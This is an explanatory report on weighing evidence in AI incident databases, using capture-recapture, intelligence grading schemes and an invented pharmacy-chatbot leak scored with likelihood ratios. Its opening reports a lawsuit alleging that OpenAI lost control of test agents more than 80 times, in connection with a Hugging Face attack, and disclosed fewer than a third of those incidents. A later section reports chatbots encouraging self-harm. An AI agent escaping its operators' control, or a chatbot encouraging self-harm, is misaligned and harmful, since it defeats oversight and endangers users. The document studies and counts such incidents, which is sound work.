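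On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for endangering and misleading the public. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem.

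According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. If both numbers are right, the public had heard of at most a third of them.

These are allegations in a document written to win a case, so they call for the same caution as the railroad's account of its accident. The two totals may also be based on different definitions of losing control. Still, Bonta attributes the larger number to OpenAI itself, so OpenAI could easily refute it if it were wrong, and no one disputes it in the replies that Boone quotes.

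The accounts also differ on who noticed the attack. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff had seen something odd without realising what it was.

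### How incidents drop out of the news

The attack on Hugging Face was dramatic and involved a famous company, so it was always likely to make the news once somebody disclosed it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that news-based databases contain only a fraction of AI harms. They have too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few harms that are slow or spread thinly over many people. An incident can drop out at several stages:

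- Somebody has to notice the harm and connect it with AI. A job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects may never find out that an algorithm was involved.
- That person has to tell someone. Many people have no reason to contact a journalist, and an employee may be afraid to.
- A journalist has to think it worth a story. One death is news, while a small loss to each of a million people may not be.
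- A database has to pick the story up. An editor who searches in English will miss most of what appears only in Turkish.

Editors then decide how many incidents an entry covers, which can matter more than all the earlier stages. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which US users asked a chatbot for support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. An AI model estimated that these entries represented two conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

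Six of the 2025 entries were about individuals, three were about safety tests, and three each covered many people. Nearly all of the estimated harm must come from the three that covered many people, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The problem grew sixfold in a year when measured by entries and at least five-thousandfold when measured by conversations, but neither figure shows how much more dangerous chatbots became.

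As Mengesha and colleagues explain, a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Suppose that use of a chatbot triples, each conversation becomes a third less likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report the harm that occurs. The number of recorded incidents will quadruple, even though the chatbot has become safer.

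Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating harm and use separately and comparing how fast each grows. A constant bias doesn't affect the growth rate, because a list that always misses nine incidents in ten will still double when the real number doubles. But the method does not help when publicity changes how many people report incidents, as it did with Toyota. They would rather give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

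### Estimating what both lists missed

Researchers can sometimes use two lists of incidents to estimate how many are on neither. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, tags them and puts them back, then catches some more. If 40% of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about 40% of the fish in the lake.

Suppose the media covered 400 AI incidents in a year, regulators have files on 100, and 40 are on both lists. The media therefore covered 40% of the incidents that regulators knew about. If they also covered 40% of all the others, 400 is 40% of the total:

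estimated total = 400 × 100 / 40 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 460 different incidents, so the other 540 are on neither.

The estimate assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other, which will often be false. Suppose journalists found 20 of the 40 shared incidents by reading the regulators' files. Without those files, the media would have covered 380 incidents and shared only 20 with the regulators, and the estimate would be 380 × 100 / 20 = 1,900. Journalists' use of the files increased the overlap and so lowered the estimate by nearly half.

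Severe incidents cause a similar error, because they are more likely to appear on both lists even if journalists and regulators never talk to each other. The bottom row of this table has the same numbers as before, but here the incidents are of two kinds.

| Incidents | Media | Regulators | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 60 | 30 | 200 |
| Minor | 300 | 40 | 10 | 1,200 |
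| All, treated as one group | 400 | 100 | 40 | 1,000 |

Separate estimates for the two groups add up to 1,400 incidents, so treating them as one group misses 400. Statisticians often divide the data this way, but they can do so only for differences they know about.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose half of the regulators' files concern failures inside companies that journalists could not have heard about. Journalists then covered 40 of the 50 they could have heard about, or 80%, so their 400 stories imply only about 500 such incidents. The method also can't count incidents that had no chance of being on either list, such as a loss of control that a company keeps to itself and that falls below the legal threshold.

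An analyst also has to recognise when two records describe the same incident. If the analyst misses 10 of the 40 matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,333. Outsiders cannot match records against the confidential state AI filings, though a state office could. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would be a poor substitute, since both depend on the press and will tend to miss the same incidents.

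### Deaths caused by police

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics and news-media-based data sources* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared two lists of people killed by US police in 2015 and found the news-based list far more complete than the official one. The official list came from death certificates, while the Guardian newspaper compiled the other, The Counted, from news reports and readers' tips.

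| Where the death appeared | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Both lists | 487 |
| The Counted only | 599 |
| Official figures only | 36 |
| Neither (estimated) | 44 |

The Counted had 1,086 deaths and the official figures had 523, with 487 deaths appearing in both. Capture–recapture gives an estimated total of 1,086 × 523 / 487, or about 1,166. By that estimate, the newspaper found 93% of the deaths and the government 45%.

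Officials had recorded these deaths, but not as police killings. The official count includes a death only if the coroner or medical examiner mentions the police on the death certificate. Otherwise, the death usually looks like an ordinary homicide. The count was much more likely to miss deaths that did not involve a gun, such as those after police used a Taser, and deaths outside the richest counties. Records of AI incidents could have the same gap. For example, a hospital may carefully record that a patient got the wrong dose but not that software recommended it.

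The true total may be somewhat above 1,166, because a notorious killing is more likely to be on both lists. But even if both lists missed 500 deaths rather than the estimated 44, The Counted would still have found about two thirds of all the deaths and the government about a third.

Journalists may not do as well with AI incidents. When the police kill someone, there is a body, a name and usually a local reporter to write about it, and the name makes it easy to match the journalists' list with the official one. A person misled by a chatbot may not know it. Still, the police data show that an official list can be less complete than a journalists' list, even when officials have a legal duty to keep it.

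### What official silence proves

Suppose a news story describes an AI incident and the regulator has no record of it. The lack of a record counts more heavily against the story if the regulator records a larger share of real incidents of that kind. If that share is r, the likelihood ratio for finding no record is about 1 − r, because an incident that never happened will almost certainly leave no record.

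The table shows what silence does to a reader who starts out thinking that the story is as likely to be true as false.

| Share of real incidents on record | Silence multiplies the odds by | Probability falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (The Counted) | 0.07 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 45% (official police figures) | 0.55 | 36% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 49% |

If regulators record half of all real incidents, the absence of a reported incident from their records halves the odds that it happened, but if they record only 2%, its absence barely changes the odds. In 2015, a rumour of a police killing that was missing from the Guardian's list was probably false, but one that was missing only from the official figures could easily have been true.

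Companies reported only 1.7% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to their investors, so their silence towards investors is close to the bottom row. If Xinhua's figures from the California lawsuit are right, OpenAI's silence about any particular loss of control should have lowered the odds that it had happened by no more than about a third.

An incident's absence from two lists is stronger evidence that it didn't happen than its absence from one, though often not by much. In the example with 1,000 incidents, 540 are on neither list, so a reader who thought an incident was 50% likely to have happened, and then found it on neither list, should lower that estimate only to about 35%.

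The share also has to match the kind of incident. A regulator might receive reports of nearly every death but almost none of agents escaping from tests. California's officials placed the Hugging Face attack below their threshold, so the lack of a mandatory report about a similar attack would not be evidence that it didn't happen. The lack of a report also means very little before the filing deadline has passed.

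The state AI filings are confidential, so outsiders will find nothing whether or not an incident happened. Finding no filing therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and a company's defenders could not fairly use it to argue that a story is false.

Driverless car crashes are different, because companies must report serious ones within days and anyone can read the reports. If a news story says a driverless taxi killed someone and no report has appeared a few months later, a reader has good reason to doubt that account.

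## How a database could weigh and display both kinds of report

Few readers of an incident database will trace a news story to its source or work out how much to infer from a regulator's silence. An editor could do both once for each entry and display the result. The procedure described here is a proposal based on the findings about witnesses, copying and official records. No database has adopted it as a standard, and nobody has tested whether editors would apply it consistently.

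Intelligence officers and drug-safety experts have graded uncertain reports for decades, so editors can borrow from their schemes and avoid some of their problems.

### Existing ways to grade reports

During the Second World War, British naval intelligence devised the best-known scheme for rating information, and NATO still uses it. For each piece of information, an officer rates the source with a letter and the information itself with a number.

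| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, quotes NATO's 2003 definition of an A source as one that is "tried and trusted". A source that nobody has used before gets an F. Information gets a 1 only if it agrees with something already on file from a different source, so three articles copied from one post would not qualify. Because the source and the information are graded separately, the system can record a good source who passes on something absurd (A5) or a known liar whose story is confirmed (E1).

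In practice, people struggle to assign the two grades independently. Officers mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, perhaps because they judge how believable the information is by the source's reputation.

People also interpret the codes inconsistently. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains used the codes on reports to choose which of two camps the enemy was more likely to attack. In a separate task, they gave each code a probability. In about a third of cases, these probabilities did not support their choices.

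More recently, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but less trustworthy. The difference in accuracy ratings did not appear with less extreme codes, or among 175 members of the public. Still, a grade is not much help if trained people rank two reports in opposite orders for accuracy and trust.

The number is more useful than the letter for an AI incident database. The letter would rarely help, because most people who describe an incident have no track record and would get an F.

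The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which manages its drug-safety reports, grade how likely it is that a medicine caused a patient's reaction. The main WHO-UMC categories are certain, probable, possible and unlikely. Assessors consider the timing, other explanations and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. For example, a rash might appear two days after the first dose and fade once the patient stops. The link is probable if nothing else is likely to explain the rash, but only possible if the patient also had an infection that can cause rashes. To rate the link certain, doctors may need to see the rash return when the patient takes the drug again.

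Engineers can run much the same test on software. They remove an update, check that the fault goes away, then restore the update and see whether the fault comes back.

The scheme has two further categories, one for cases awaiting more information and one for cases where the information is inadequate or contradictory and nobody can get more. An incident database needs both, because a day-old post that nobody has looked into is different from a doubtful one.

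### What AI incident databases record about evidence

Editors at the AI Incident Database already judge evidence, but the database keeps little record of their judgements. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to consider how close a source was to the event, how openly it explains where its facts came from, and whether it comes from the developer, the injured party, a regulator or a journalist. They also rank the sources an editor should prefer when creating an entry:

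1. a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure;
2. an independent report with clear sourcing;
3. a specialist or local report with facts that nobody else has;
4. a first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

This order resembles the policy of trusting accountable records first. It makes sense for choosing a clear and lasting document to summarise, but it is a worse guide to what to believe, because the news stories ranked second may have taken their facts from the post ranked fourth.

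An entry has no field for the strength of the evidence, and the closest substitute is the wording of the title. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" for claims, and can state the event directly once a company admits it or a court formally finds a violation. "Allegedly" can therefore describe both a claim from a lawsuit with hundreds of pages of exhibits and one from a post with a single screenshot.

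Some entries carry further labels. Paeth and colleagues describe annotations, covering 188 incidents in 2024, that mark technical causes as "known" or "potential" and keep the passages that support them. Editors of the AI Incident Database have also assessed companies' responses to their own incidents. In one example, about a network that used Facebook accounts to manipulate people, they credit Facebook with a detailed response but note that it left out how it would prevent a repeat. Editors seldom have a response to assess. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report that after the database began collecting responses, only 5.8% of new incidents had one from the developer or deployer.

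The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies the same database's incidents and shows a "classification confidence" for each. The score appears to measure how well an incident fits its category, so a report of an event that never happened could still score high.

The OECD wants governments and databases to collect the same information about incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, seven of them compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, the severity, the type of harm, supporting material and details about the submitter. Submitters must rate how severe the incident was, but not how sure they are that it happened. They must also state their relation to it. Users and affected people have their own options, but a bystander who saw the incident and a researcher who read about it would probably both choose the option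 for people with "partial or substantial knowledge".

AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires a real name and links to "high quality, trusted" coverage or research. A user with a transcript but no coverage would have no suitable link to enter.

Two new fields for each report would fill most of these gaps. One would record how the author knows about the incident, and the other which earlier report, if any, the author relied on.

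### An invented incident, from first post to filing

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about prescriptions. A customer posts that she asked about a refill and the chatbot replied with another patient's name and medicines. She includes a share link to the whole conversation.

The editor first writes down the exact question, which is whether the chatbot showed a customer a real patient's prescription. The link makes it likely that the chatbot produced those words. But the customer may have staged the conversation with hidden instructions, or the chatbot may have made the patient up. The editor saves a copy of the page straight away but keeps it private, since it may contain a stranger's medical details.

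More reports arrive over the next seven weeks. The editor traces each one to its source and gives it a likelihood ratio, taking earlier reports into account. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Day | Report | Where its information came from | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None yet | | | 1% |
| 1 | Customer's post with share link | Her own conversation | 40 | 29% |
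| 2–3 | Three news stories | The customer's post | 1 | 29% |
| 4 | Second customer's post | Memory and the news | 1.5 | 38% |
| 6 | Company statement | Company staff | 3 | 64% |
| 50 | Regulatory filing | Company staff and logs | 200 | 99.7% |

The ratio of 40 is based on an assumed 20% chance that a real leak would lead to a post like this, and an assumed 0.5% chance that somebody would produce an equally convincing post without a leak.

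The three news stories add no evidence because journalists would have written about the post whether or not it was true, so the editor groups them under the post. If one of the journalists had telephoned the named patient and confirmed the medicines, that story would have counted as a new source.

A database that groups reports of the same incident can still keep each one, because a duplicate may add details. Wei and Heim give the example of US records of aircraft hitting wildlife, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

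The second customer says the same thing happened to him a month ago, but he has no transcript and mentions having read the news. After that much publicity, someone might post this even if there had been no leak. His post still gets 1.5 rather than 1 because a real leak would probably have affected other people too.

The company says in its statement that it knows about the post and has switched off the prescription feature while it investigates. A cautious company might do the same after a hoax, so the ratio is only 3.

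The filing is much stronger evidence. American pharmacies must report leaks of health information affecting 500 or more people to the federal health department, normally within 60 days of discovery, and the department publishes a list. In this filing, the company says its chatbot disclosed 1,140 patients' prescriptions. It has little reason to report a leak that never happened, so the editor estimates the probability of such a filing at 0.6 if there was a leak and 0.003 if there was not.

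The editor then changes one assumption at a time to see which of them matter.

| Assumption | Probability before the filing | Probability after the filing |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 64% | 99.7% |
| The link shows only the last answer, so the post's ratio is 5 | 18% | 98% |
| The second customer has a transcript dated before the news, with a ratio of 40 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| The editor wrongly gives each news story a ratio of 3 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

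Counting three copied stories as independent reports raises the estimate as much as finding a real second transcript. An editor who doesn't trace the stories to their source could therefore publish the same 98% estimate with far less evidence.

Before the filing, the answer depends heavily on what the link shows, but afterwards the link hardly matters. If the deadline had passed with no filing on the list, the estimate would have fallen from 64% to only about 42%, since on these numbers four in ten real leaks would never appear there, some because they affected fewer than 500 people.

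The entry should therefore change over time. In the first week, the editor could label the incident "possible" and explain that the label depends on whether the customer shared the whole conversation. After the filing, the editor could change the label to "well supported". The old label and its date should stay visible, along with the first version of each account.

The OECD's monitor would currently handle this incident badly. The OECD says its system writes an entry's summary when it adds the entry. The monitor would probably summarise the three news stories in the first week and record any coverage of the filing as a second incident.

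### Separate answers about occurrence, cause and frequency

The 99.7% applies only to whether the leak happened. Readers may also want to know what caused it and how common such leaks are. A single grade for the whole entry would hide how little anyone knows about either.

Suppose the company also says that a faulty software update caused the leak. The entry could then display three answers.

| Question | Record that usually helps most | Answer in the pharmacy entry |
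|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | An early first-hand account with a transcript, or an official filing | Well supported by a customer's transcript and the company's filing |
| What caused it? | The developer's logs, preferably after an outsider has examined them | Possibly a software update; only the company says so |
| How common is it? | A count from the logs, together with the amount of use | 1,140 patients by the company's count; number of conversations unknown |

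On the first question, neither kind of record always takes priority. The customer's post was the best evidence for seven weeks, and for most AI incidents no filing will ever replace the informal report. When a filing contains a damaging admission, it should usually settle the matter.

The filing is less reliable on the cause. Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution can be a good authority on what it did while remaining "self-protective about responsibility". A company can more easily blame an update than a manager who ignored a warning. The editor could use the WHO-UMC term "possible" for the company's explanation until an outsider has seen the logs or somebody has reproduced the fault.

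Neither customer's post is much evidence of how common the problem was. The filing gives the number of patients but not the number of conversations, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible figure for exposure. A database could leave frequency blank for most entries, which would be more honest than letting readers guess it from the number of articles.

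### Objections to grading

The most serious objection is that a number such as 64% looks like a measurement, although an editor has guessed every part of it. Nobody has data on how often customers stage conversations with pharmacy chatbots. Two editors could reasonably choose ratios of 10 and 100 for the same post and get very different probabilities.

For this reason the database should publish the label and the assumption it depends on, and keep the numbers in a working note for anyone who wants to check them. The calculation still shows the editor which fact is most worth finding out. In the pharmacy case, opening the link to see whether it includes the whole conversation would take a minute and could move the estimate from 64% to 18%.

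The Army captains were inconsistent even with codes that had written definitions, so labels do not remove the problem. Having several people grade the same entry should help. When 15 trained raters judged the reasoning in 64 intelligence-style reports, individual ratings were unreliable, but averages across raters had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommended groups of at least three raters. Judging reasoning differs from judging whether a leak happened, so three may not be the right number for incident editors.

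The second objection is that editors do not have the time. Richards and colleagues counted 4,743 reports on 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025, with up to 58 reports on a single incident. At ten minutes per report, one person would need about 20 working weeks to trace them all, and using three graders would add to that total. Atherton and McGregor's guide has a "60-Second Check" for ordinary submissions, which gives some idea of how much time editors can spare.

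Editors could start by grading only new entries. They have to read each report anyway to decide which incident it belongs to, so noting where its facts came from should add little work. Software can flag copied passages. Editors could save likelihood ratios and second opinions for incidents that are severe, disputed or likely to influence policy. A ratio adds nothing to an entry where the company has admitted the event and nobody disputes it.

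Grading might also discourage people from reporting. A customer who sees "doubtful" beside her own post may feel accused of lying and not bother to report again. Companies could worry that a label such as "well supported" might help someone sue them. Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems rarely both help people learn from failures and hold companies responsible, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer a report. A grade is milder than a fine, but it could also make companies somewhat less willing to report.

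The database can reduce this risk by grading claims, not the people who make them, which is another reason to drop NATO's letter. New reports should start as "awaiting information" rather than "doubtful". The database could also keep unexamined reports separate from graded incidents, as American aviation does. Turri and Dzombak (2022) describe one aviation database in which official investigators have examined every accident, and another that holds more than a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and other aviation workers.

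It is unclear whether grades would put people off, and some might take more care over a report if they knew an editor would examine it. A database could test this by telling a random half of the visitors to its submission form that editors will grade the evidence, then comparing how many people in each half finish the form and how many attach a transcript.
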